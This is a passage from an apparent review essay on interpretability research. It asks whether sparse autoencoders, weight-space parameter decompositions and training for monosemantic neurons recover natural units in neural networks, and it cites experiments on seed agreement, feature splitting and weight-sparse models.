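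The stability score depends heavily on how many latents are active. Reducing the number from 50 to 20 raised the score from 39 to 85 percent for TopK SAEs. Random directions in the same space would score about 37 and 78 percent, so a high score is little evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. Random directions would reconstruct the activations badly, which makes the fidelity score more informative. But each of these SAEs had about 221,000 latents for 300,000 activation vectors, almost enough to give every vector its own latent.

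More importantly, this kind of stability concerns separation within one dictionary, and it doesn't imply that another training run would find the same units. In Smith's example of colours and shapes, two dictionaries with no unit in common can both meet the condition. If the six separate latents are perpendicular, their overlap is 0, and the limit is 1/3 because two are active at a time. The nine composed latents overlap by up to 0.5, but their limit is 1 because only one is active at a time.

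Hu and colleagues also prove that if a set of atoms exists and each active atom is strong enough to stand out from the interference, some SAE with thresholds recovers the set exactly. They construct this SAE from the atoms, but they don't show that training would find it or that no other set of atoms would fit the activations equally well.

### The same SAE trained twice

Paulo and Belrose tested agreement between runs by training SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. The order of latents differs between runs, so they matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, using an algorithm that maximizes total similarity. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

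Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Two random directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions would practically never have a similarity of 0.7, so chance can't explain even the 30 percent. But if SAEs simply listed the features of a network, nearly all the latents should have matched. Many of the unmatched ones also looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could correctly predict whether a text activated it about 87 percent of the time. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only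 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. An analyst who trained only the second SAE might never have learned of the first latent.

Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did, which fits the 94 percent agreement that Leask and colleagues found between two SAEs of the same size. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a universal list of features. They attribute the disagreement to the training loss, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve). That explanation is about the training method, so it leaves open whether the network has natural units.

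### More data and longer training

SAEs may disagree because researchers train them on too little data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, the shares of latents that matched the reference by the same strict standard were 2, 17 and 29 percent for a variant of TopK, and 28, 41 and 47 percent for a standard SAE. Reconstruction was already very close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so two dictionaries can reconstruct almost equally well even when most of their latents differ.

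Some of this agreement may arise because the two training runs began with the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched latents have the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely otherwise. In one of these pairs, the latent responded to the word "average" and statistical expressions after the short run, but to mathematical formatting after the long one.

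Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same latents if training reaches the best possible solution and there is only one such solution, apart from the order of the latents. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data won't make different runs agree.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, training SAEs for GPT-2 on up to 10 billion tokens. With more training, the share of latents that recurred in almost no other run fell, then levelled off at about 8 percent. More training therefore removes some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

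### Subspaces that recur where latents don't

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. This is easier to satisfy than Paulo and Belrose's standard, which also covers the encoder. They then compared types of SAE with roughly the same number of active latents:

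| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of other runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The network was the same in every row, so the network alone can't explain a low rate of agreement. The SAEs that agreed most also left the most variance unexplained, so they may agree partly because they leave out whatever is hard to divide consistently.

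In the TopK SAEs, removing the latents that recurred damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions far more than removing those that did not. This was true even though the researchers removed four non-recurring latents for every recurring one, to compensate for the non-recurring ones firing less often. The non-recurring latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automated descriptions mentioned parts of words for 39 percent of them, compared with 11 percent of the recurring ones.

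Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents whose directions differed between runs still spanned much the same subspace. They used artificial data to show how this can happen. The data had 32 dimensions and 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, and eight features were active at a time. SAEs trained with different seeds found the other 80 features almost every time, but a latent in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

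Even if 20 directions in the plane are spread evenly around a circle, neighbours are only 18 degrees apart and overlap by 0.95, far above the limit of 1/3 for just two active units. Two numbers fix any point in the plane, so many combinations of the 20 features produce the same point. Each SAE has to choose a set of directions, and many sets fit the data almost equally well.

It is less clear how much of the disagreement in real networks this explains. The latents that failed to recur in GPT-2 effectively filled about 60 percent of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for the recurring ones. A subspace that large is a much vaguer unit than a plane, and it's less surprising that different runs share it. Ghosh and colleagues also cite Lan and colleagues, who found that SAE latents span similar spaces even across different language models. This is encouraging for universality,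 but it too leaves open how to divide those spaces.

A control experiment gives better evidence that some latents reflect the network. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights. Far fewer latents recurred across seeds, although automated descriptions of the random model's latents could still score well. The SAEs shared data and a training method in both experiments, so the data and method alone can't explain the agreement on the trained model.

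### Several explanations of one network

Analysts can also disagree about a network's computation even when they study the same neurons. They may isolate a circuit that reproduces some behaviour and then interpret it, or start from a possible algorithm and search the activations for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tried both approaches on small networks that computed logical functions. Neither gave a unique explanation, because different circuits reproduced the same behaviour and different algorithms fitted the same network.

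Suppose a network has to determine whether an odd number of three switches are on. It could combine the first two switches and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first. If it does both and averages the results, an analyst looking for a small circuit that gives the right answers could find either one, even though the two have different intermediate steps.

In this case the network still has definite parts, and the analysts disagree because each stopped after finding a circuit sufficient for the behaviour. Switching off each circuit in turn would reveal both. But stricter tests may not always leave a single explanation. Requiring natural units is therefore more demanding than requiring an explanation that works, and an analyst who only needs to predict some behaviour may not need natural units.

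### Why analyses disagree

Disagreement between analyses could mean that the network has no natural units, that its units are larger than single directions, or that the methods are too weak to find them.

The result of the control with random weights would be hard to explain if networks had no natural units at all. About half the latents in the TopK SAEs recurred in nearly every run, and they carried most of what the model used for its predictions. However, those runs shared a training objective, so they show only that the trained network and the objective together determine many latents. A different objective might consistently produce different ones. An SAE that divides a circle of angles into arcs might even divide it at the same points each time because some angles are more common in the data. Agreement between methods with different assumptions would be stronger evidence of natural units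 than agreement between any number of seeds.

Weak methods clearly cause some of the disagreement, since it shrinks with more data and longer training and varies with the type of SAE. Units larger than single latents would explain why some of it remains. If they are the reason, dictionaries made of small blocks should agree across seeds in the regions where single latents don't. A recurring block of two or three dimensions would be much better evidence for such units than a recurring subspace that fills most of a layer.

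These explanations can each be true of different parts of the same network. One region of activation space may contain directions that every good method finds, while another contains a plane in which any choice of directions is partly arbitrary. Analysts who disagree about the directions in such a plane are describing the same plane using different coordinates.

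## Dividing a network's weights instead of its activations

Two sets of coordinates that describe a network's activations equally well may not fit its weights equally well. Six separate latents and nine composed ones can describe Smith's colours and shapes equally well, but the next layer may process blue using the same weights whatever the shape. Some researchers therefore divide the weights into pieces, called parameter components, that each do a separate job. This approach currently offers the strongest technical case for natural units, because the pieces are parts of the network itself and not of a second network trained to imitate it.

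Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues began this line of work in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They treat a network's weights as one long list of numbers and a component as another list of the same length. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, they contend that those weights form a single component. Removing it should change the output when the network uses the fact and not otherwise. One could also describe the network neuron by neuron, but in their view this would be needlessly long and would not divide the network into its natural parts.

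### Four requirements

The most developed version, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, sets four requirements:

1. The components add up to the network's weights.
2. Only a few components matter on any given input.
3. The output stays the same when one removes the components that don't matter, in any combination, wholly or partly.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

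The fourth requirement rules out calling the whole network one component, which would satisfy the other three. The third, free removal, is strict enough that two components count as needed even if they cancel each other out. Removing both would change nothing, but removing only one would.

The third requirement also rules out a weight-based version of Borges's Funes, with a separate component for every training input. Each component would produce the right output on its own input when all the others are off, and a leftover component would make the sum equal the network's weights. One could build this without looking inside the network, and it would explain nothing. It fails the requirement because switching the other components back on would ruin the output.

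The 2025 method of Braun and colleagues estimated each component's importance from gradients, without such a test, and trained the most important few to reproduce the network's output. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but every component took as much memory as the whole network, and the analyst had to decide in advance how many components should be active.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both problems. They split each weight matrix into rank-one matrices of the form $\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^\top$. Such a component measures how far the incoming activations point along its read direction $\mathbf{v}$ and writes that amount along $\mathbf{u}$. A second network predicts each component's importance $g$ on each input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the component by

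$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength. The loss penalises both changes in the output and high importance, so a component should get a high value only where removing it would do damage.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted the method to transformers. They decomposed GPT-2 Small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing one or two components made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport for one athlete and had little effect on its prediction for the other. The model could still name Tiger Woods as golf's most famous athlete with the golf component suppressed, so the component seems to link the player to the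 sport but not the reverse.

Removing components at random rarely produces the worst combination. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore also searches for the removals that damage the output most and trains the components to withstand them. Without this step, Bushnaq and colleagues could find combinations of supposedly unneeded components whose removal made the reconstruction worse than random.

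### Why free removal blocks splitting

Suppose part of a network copies a two-dimensional quantity, such as the angle of a curve, unchanged from one layer to the next. Its weights form a 2 × 2 identity matrix, which can be split into two components that each copy one coordinate. Both components are necessary for most inputs.

An analyst could cut this mechanism into narrow pieces so that each input needs only one active component. Suppose the directions A = (0.5, 0.87), B = (0.5, −0.87) and C = (−1, 0) from the two-neuron example are common inputs. The piece for A is $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{A}^\top$, which reads and writes along A. On input A, it gives exactly the right output by itself, and the pieces for B and C do the same for their inputs. A sparsity penalty would favour this arrangement.

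Free removal requires that the output also stay right when the supposedly unneeded pieces are on. Both B and C have an overlap of −0.5 with A, so on input A their pieces add −0.5**B** and −0.5**C**:

| Pieces switched on | Output for input A | Length | Error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | None |
| A and B | (0.25, 1.30) | 1.32 | 19 degrees |
| A, B and C | (0.75, 1.30) | 1.5 | None |

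The output is too large in the last two rows, and in the last it also points the wrong way. Finer cuts make the error worse, and with 20 pieces spaced evenly around the circle, switching them all on would make the output ten times too large.

Scaling the three pieces by two thirds makes them add up to the identity matrix, which meets the first requirement. But the piece for A then supplies only two thirds of the output on input A, and the other two pieces have to supply the rest. Each of these inputs now needs all three pieces, whereas no input needed more than two with the original pair, so splitting has increased the number of pieces needed per input when it was meant to reduce it.

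A network that uses the same three directions separately needs three components instead of two. In the original example, a later layer multiplies the activations by A, B and C and applies ReLU to each result. One component can carry out each multiplication. On input A, the components for B and C produce −0.5, or −0.25 at half strength, and ReLU turns either value into zero. Those two components therefore pass the test of free removal, and each input needs only one component. The activations entering the weights are identical in the two networks, so nobody could tell from them alone that one network divides best into two parts and the other into three.

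Free removal doesn't always determine which components to divide the copying network into. If the network's inputs come from all around the circle, any two perpendicular directions work equally well, so only the number of components is fixed.

### Components with two jobs

Free removal also does little to stop a component from being too broad. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some components seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed strongly along the read direction and another when they pointed strongly the opposite way. Separating the two computations wouldn't reduce the number of components needed on any input, so the first three requirements give no reason to do it.

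They therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency with which a component matters. If a component matters on a fraction $f$ of $N$ tokens, its penalty per token is roughly $f \log_2(fN)$. The penalty for one component that matters half the time is $0.5\log_2(0.5N)$. The combined penalty for two that each matter a quarter of the time is $0.5\log_2(0.25N)$, which is 0.5 less. This favours separating jobs that fall on different tokens, while free removal should prevent training from splitting a single job.

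So it is largely this extra penalty that pushes each component towards one meaning, and the analyst decides how heavily to weight it. Bushnaq and colleagues report that weighting the penalty too lightly tends to give fewer components, with more of them polysemantic. They aren't confident that the penalty is the best choice, and say the field lacks a principled measure of how simple a component is.

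### The test on a language model

They tried the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition covered 24 weight matrices and allowed for 38,912 components, but used only about 10,000 of them. An average of 205 mattered on each token.

Some of these components span parts of the network that the architecture separates, such as attention heads. In the second layer, one pair of components directed attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query component of that pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query component had little effect. Researchers often study heads one by one, which in this case would have led them to find several copies of the mechanism instead of one.

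To test for feature splitting, the researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original capacity. The number of live components, meaning those active at least once per million tokens, stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. Sparsity and accuracy also hardly changed. But the number of live latents in transcoders grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, as expected from feature splitting.

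This is the best evidence so far that the number of parts can depend on the network rather than on the size of the dictionary. But the researchers varied only the capacity. The number of live components also depends on the strength of the penalties used in training and on the definition of "live". The figure of about 10,000 for the original decomposition counts every component with an average importance above one in a million. And a stable count doesn't show what the components mean, since a method that reliably merged the same pairs of jobs would produce a plateau too.

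A second comparison, of how often latents and components split, is weaker evidence than it appears. In a transcoder dictionary of about 4,000 latents, 57 percent had more than one close match in a dictionary eight times as large, which suggests that they had split. Only 2.7 percent of components did over the same eightfold increase. However, components from different runs often don't resemble each other closely, so some may count as unsplit only because they have no close match at all.

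### Meaning, agreement and accuracy

Bushnaq and colleagues used an intruder test to measure how coherent the components' triggers were. They gave a language model several texts on which a component is active and one on which it isn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Components scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the network's final output. The components reached this level only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. That cutoff seems reasonable, since it barely affected the accuracy of the reconstruction, but it is another threshold that the analyst sets.

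Agreement between runs was only moderate. For each component in one run, the researchers found the most similar one in another run with a different random seed. The table gives the average similarities:

| What they compared | Trained | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one components | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Ordinary per-layer transcoders reached 0.81, but those trained on the network's final output, which is closer to how the components are trained, reached only 0.44. The training objective may therefore explain much of the gap. Even so, natural units should recur more reliably than this.

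Components recur more reliably on narrow tasks. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed the same model for just two inputs, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". One large catch-all component held whatever these inputs didn't use. Two runs with different seeds agreed strongly, especially on read directions. Of the 77 components found for both inputs together, 69 also turned up when the researchers decomposed the model for one input at a time. But these components capture only what the chosen inputs use, so a full decomposition might find different ones.

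The components also fall short of the third requirement. The average divergence between the model's predictions and the original ones was 0.83 with 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, and 40, a drastic change, with 320 steps. Keeping only the components with an importance above zero raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training.

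However, perfect robustness may be the wrong target. Suppose a network in superposition has 100 idle components, half of which add 0.01 to some output and half of which subtract 0.01, so that their effects cancel. A search that removes only the negative ones leaves an error of 0.5, although the network wasn't using any of them. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this problem by making the search reuse the same removals across many inputs when they evaluate a decomposition. They have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to require, and suggest considering which removals an analyst might realistically want to make. So even if parts must be freely removable, the choice of parts still depends partly on the analyst's purposes.

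Some test of this kind still seems necessary. In one example, the model has to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". A circuit of 14 components gave the right answer when all other components were off, but failed completely when the search could switch some of them back on. An analyst who tested only the first condition would have wrongly concluded that the 14 components did the whole computation.

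### Editing a model by hand

If a component does separate work, changing it should change that work and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a component that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would turn emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects elsewhere.

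They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard way to train a small change to a model's weights. LoRA trained on only ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby text but more on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects on both. The researchers chose emoticons because a few components seemed to handle nothing else, and they call the example "cherry picked". There were six such components in that one matrix, and the edit doesn't show whether they have six different functions or share one.

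Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a stricter test on a larger, 12-layer model. In two pairs of components specific to "np" and "pd", they swapped the write directions within each pair, rescaling them to fit. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Nothing in the components' training had rewarded this, and the result is good evidence that they read and write what they appear to. However, the researchers tried the swap only on these two pairs, and they acknowledge that short memorised phrases are an easy case.

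### Grouping the pieces

A rank-one component can carry only one number at a time, and many mechanisms need more. Christensen and Smith trained a small transformer to find an earlier marker in a sequence and copy the token that followed it. One matrix had to pass on which of 128 tokens to copy. The decomposition used 11 components, about five at a time, for what one would naturally call a single job.

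Analysts therefore need a rule for grouping components. Bushnaq and colleagues use description length, with a setting $\alpha$ for how much it costs to have larger groups. Take two components that matter equally often, and let $q$ be the chance that one matters when the other does. With $k$ groups in total, merging the two shortens the description if

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1 - q} \cdot \frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

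With 10,000 groups, two components merge if they coincide more than about 13 percent of the time when $\alpha = 1$, or about 60 percent when $\alpha = 10$. Researchers therefore still have to choose how finely to divide the network when they group its components. They didn't tune this setting carefully and rarely used the groups, because most components were interpretable alone. The rule also counts only components that matter on the same token, so it can't join parts of a mechanism that act at different positions in the text.

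### Larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) independently tested the adversarial method on one weight matrix in each of three larger models, with poor results. The intruder scores were 37 percent for GPT-2 Small, 20 percent for Gemma 2 2B and 22 percent for Qwen 3 8B, so the Gemma and Qwen scores were no better, or barely better, than guessing. Ignoring importance values below 0.1 raised the scores to 53, 22 and 26 percent. Removing the components that seemed to affect a chosen feature most had no more specific an effect than removing random components.

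These results may understate what the method can do. Bushnaq and colleagues say it needs extensive tuning for each new model, but Cao and colleagues used the same loss weights for all three models and trained on 2 billion tokens, compared with about 13 billion in the original work. Still, the favourable evidence for free removal in language models comes only from small models, the largest about the size of GPT-2 Small.

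Cao and colleagues argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone don't show which one the network uses. They tie each component to a latent that also has to help reconstruct the activations. This raised the intruder scores to between 57 and 68 percent and made the effects of removing components much more specific. But their method doesn't require free removal. When they added a version of that requirement to a transcoder, the transcoder's intruder score dropped from 54 to 18 percent on GPT-2 Small and from 60 to 22 percent on Qwen. They still think free removal could make components easier to edit independently, but say it is unclear whether such components can be obtained. Tying components to sparse latents may also bring back splitting, which free removal was meant to prevent.

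### Whether such mechanisms exist

Researchers can check a decomposition of a toy network against the functions they chose for it, but they have no such list for a language model. Braun and colleagues wrote in 2025 of finding a network's mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist". Bushnaq and colleagues consider components that meet all four requirements strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, provided one accepts the philosophical claim that networks beyond toy models have such mechanisms.

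They are also unsure how much the moderate agreement between seeds matters. Networks may learn well partly because many different settings of their weights work equally well, and many decompositions may likewise be equally good. The lookup table and the narrow slices of a circle would not be among them, so the choice between decompositions would still not be arbitrary, but a network could then have no single correct set of parts.

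## Training networks to have units with one meaning

Researchers can try to train a network so that each of its neurons has one meaning, instead of decomposing the network after training. If this works, analysts need neither an SAE nor a decomposition of the weights.

The main risk is that the neurons an analyst checks become cleaner but the mixed meanings move somewhere else. In the earlier example, a layer has two neurons and three features, A, B and C. If training gives A and B a neuron each, the network can drop C and perform worse, use a third neuron for C, or carry C elsewhere. C could then be in weak activations of the same two neurons, in other neurons that stay mixed, in another layer or in the residual stream. Cleaner neurons are therefore good evidence of less polysemanticity only if one also checks these places, the network's performance and its size.

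### Features in weak activations

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this on language models a few months before *Toy Models* appeared. They replaced the usual function in each layer of neurons with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{x})$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ lists the neurons' totals. Softmax turns these totals into positive fractions that add up to 1, with the largest total getting the largest fraction, and SoLU multiplies each total by its fraction. A signal on one neuron therefore survives almost intact, while a signal spread over several neurons shrinks.

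By itself, this change made models perform as if they were 30 to 50 percent smaller. The researchers regained the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, a step that shifts and rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. A layer with four neurons shows what this does to two signals of equal length:

| Signal | Before | After SoLU | Length after SoLU | Length after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
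| On one neuron | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | 3.8 | 2 |
| Spread over two | (2.8, 2.8, 0, 0) | (1.3, 1.3, 0, 0) | 1.9 | 2 |

SoLU leaves the second signal half as long as the first, but LayerNorm makes their lengths equal again. An analyst who inspects the activations between SoLU and LayerNorm will see a weak second signal, although later layers receive it at full strength.

Some of the researchers judged whether 60 neurons from each model were interpretable, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if they found, within a minute or two, one rule that explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to 60 percent in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 percent in the largest model, which had 64 layers.

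This test ignores weak activations. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", and found that unrelated text was much more common among the weak activations after LayerNorm than before it. Elhage and colleagues warned that LayerNorm may let superposition persist in small activations, and that an analyst could then wrongly believe they had understood every feature. The sorting was informal, and LayerNorm may also help training in other ways. Still, performance dropped when the model couldn't easily use spread-out signals and recovered when it could, as one would expect if the mixing had moved into the weak activations. The researchers later became more pessimistic about their measure because clean strong activations turned out to be poor evidence that the weak ones were clean, especially in networks designed to make the strong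 ones clean.

### Equal performance with different neurons

The ratio $r$ from *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, a neuron's strongest response divided by the sum of its responses, does take weak activations into account. Suppose there are 512 features. One neuron responds with strength 1 to a single feature and with strength 0.001 to each of the others. A second neuron responds with strength 1 to one feature, 0.5 to another and 0 to the rest. Their scores are

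$$r_1 = \frac{1}{1 + 511 \times 0.001} \approx 0.66, \qquad r_2 = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

Both are far below the 0.999 required to count as monosemantic. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would probably notice that the second neuron has two meanings but conclude that the first has only one.

The experimenters compressed 512 artificial features into 64 numbers and trained a layer of 1,024 neurons to recover them. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and got networks with the same loss but very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons fired for most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. They could also steer training towards monosemantic neurons by starting every neuron with a negative bias, a constant that keeps the neuron silent unless its input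 is strong.

A network can therefore sometimes do without polysemantic neurons and perform no worse. But these networks had twice as many neurons as features. With between 256 and 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks performed slightly worse than the others, and with more than 512 they performed better.

Even the cleanest networks, which had 64 compressed inputs, kept 65 neurons that fired for most features. With 32 compressed inputs there were 33 such neurons, and with 128 there were 130. Together these neurons pass on a faint copy of the whole input, which slightly raises the network's estimate of each feature in proportion to its apparent strength. This single job applies to all features alike, so the neurons may not combine separate meanings. They resemble the copying network in the previous section, which an analyst could divide along any two perpendicular directions.

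Superposition also remained in the layer's input and output. In a second task, the network had to read 512 features from 64 numbers and write them to 64 other numbers. It again learned roughly one neuron per feature, but the features still shared dimensions before and after the layer. Similarly, a transformer could have neurons that each represent one feature in every layer, while features still overlap in the residual stream.

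### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections between units. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them. According to *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, this is also a simple way to rule out interference weights, which connect units without doing anything useful. The constraint applies to the residual stream as well as the neurons, so fewer parts of the model can hold mixed meanings.

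The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when the rest of the model was frozen at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with comparable loss. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and nine connections. One neuron detects any quotation mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

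Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close the list wrongly. Very long lists did cause this error, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

A successful prediction like this is better evidence than a small circuit. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. But the method used to find these circuits also found one for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. One node tracked the gender of the first name in a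 sentence when the circuit ran alone, but not in the full model. Drori set the removed activations to zero instead of their average, which may have made the problem worse. Drori attributes the problem to the search method, not the sparse training.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided this problem by leaving the rest of the model intact and studying one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to pick out those places. In one run they restored the weight only at the places the program picked out, and in a second run only at the remaining places. The program passed if the first run recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance and the second recovered at most 25 percent.

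On new text, programs passed reliably for 15 percent of the nonzero weights sampled from the model by Gao and colleagues, and for 9.6 percent of those from a sparse model by Drori. The figures for two ordinary models were 1.5 and 0.4 percent. The programs could refer only to nearby tokens, so they may have missed weights with a more abstract role. They also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

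One neuron in the model by Gao and colleagues fires mainly on numbers. Its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. The neuron could still have a single meaning, since later layers receive only one activation from it, but an analyst has to choose whether to describe the neuron or its weights.

Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of weights, sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted text less well. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Wider models improved the trade-off between circuit size and ability, but the researchers found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In harder tasks, a concept was often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less so than in ordinary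 models. This may be because the models are still too narrow, or because a little superposition is useful.

### A language model with known units

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits activations instead of weights in a five-layer language model trained on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight highest activations and sets the rest to exactly zero. A feature therefore can't be spread faintly across thousands of neurons, as it could with SoLU.

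A language model described 100 of the neurons from their strongest activations, then used each description to judge which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. It was right 86.6 percent of the time, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The score was 60.5 percent for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 66.7 percent for those in an ordinary model with the same number of neurons, so the extra neurons alone don't explain the gain. As with other automated scores, a high result doesn't prove that a neuron has only one meaning.

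The sparse model needed 8,192 neurons per layer, eight times as many as the 1,024 in an ordinary model with the same loss. Its residual stream has only 256 dimensions, so here too, the directions that the clean neurons write must overlap.

Since the researchers knew which neurons produced each layer's output, they could check whether other methods would find them. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time, and compared each neuron's output direction with the most similar latent. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE, which correspond to angles of about 45 and 62 degrees. (For random directions, it would be about 0.24.)

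The SAE had nearly ideal conditions, since the layer's output was a sum of eight directions with positive strengths and the SAE had the right number of latents. It left an error of almost 4 percent, while the neurons' own directions and strengths would leave none, so it hadn't just found a different dictionary that worked equally well. The transcoder probably did better because it had to reproduce how the layer turns inputs into outputs, which rules out some dictionaries that reconstruct the outputs well.

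Korznikov and colleagues also showed how polysemanticity can arise when separate functions have to share fewer neurons. They trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the larger sparse layer. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of what each ordinary neuron represented, while about 20 ordinary neurons accounted for 80 percent of the response to each sparse neuron. One ordinary neuron combined sparse neurons that predicted body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon". The ordinary neurons' weights resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairings.

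### Whether single meaning helps or harms performance

In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) suggest that larger models perform better partly because fewer of their neurons are monosemantic. When they switched off a neuron for French, predictions of French text worsened less in a large model than in a small one. This is weak evidence, because the large model may have several monosemantic neurons for French.

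To reduce monosemanticity during training, they scored each neuron by

$$\phi = \frac{(z - \bar{z})^2}{S^2}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's current activation, $\bar{z}$ its average and $S^2$ its variance. An activation five standard deviations from the average scores 25. They replaced the activation of the highest-scoring neuron with its average, and reversed the direction of its training update so that the neuron would respond less strongly next time. (Without the reversal, training can make the response even stronger.)

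The average score on a set of language tasks for BERT, an older language model from Google, rose from 79.6 to 80.2, and to 80.5 with tuning. Three image classifiers gained at most 0.3 percentage points. But $\phi$ measures how unusual an activation is, not how many meanings the neuron has. A neuron that fires only for "Tuesday or red" would score as high as one that fires equally rarely for a single thing. The gains may instead come from training the network not to depend on any one neuron, which is also why switching off random neurons during training often helps.

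Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They measured monosemanticity differently, using neurons' incoming weights and biases, and found no consistent relation between it and model size. They then trained models on human preferences with an added penalty for similar activations on different inputs. On a toxicity test, the share of acceptable responses rose from 44 to 56 percent for Llama 2 7B, but only from 56 to 57 percent for the newer Llama 3 8B.

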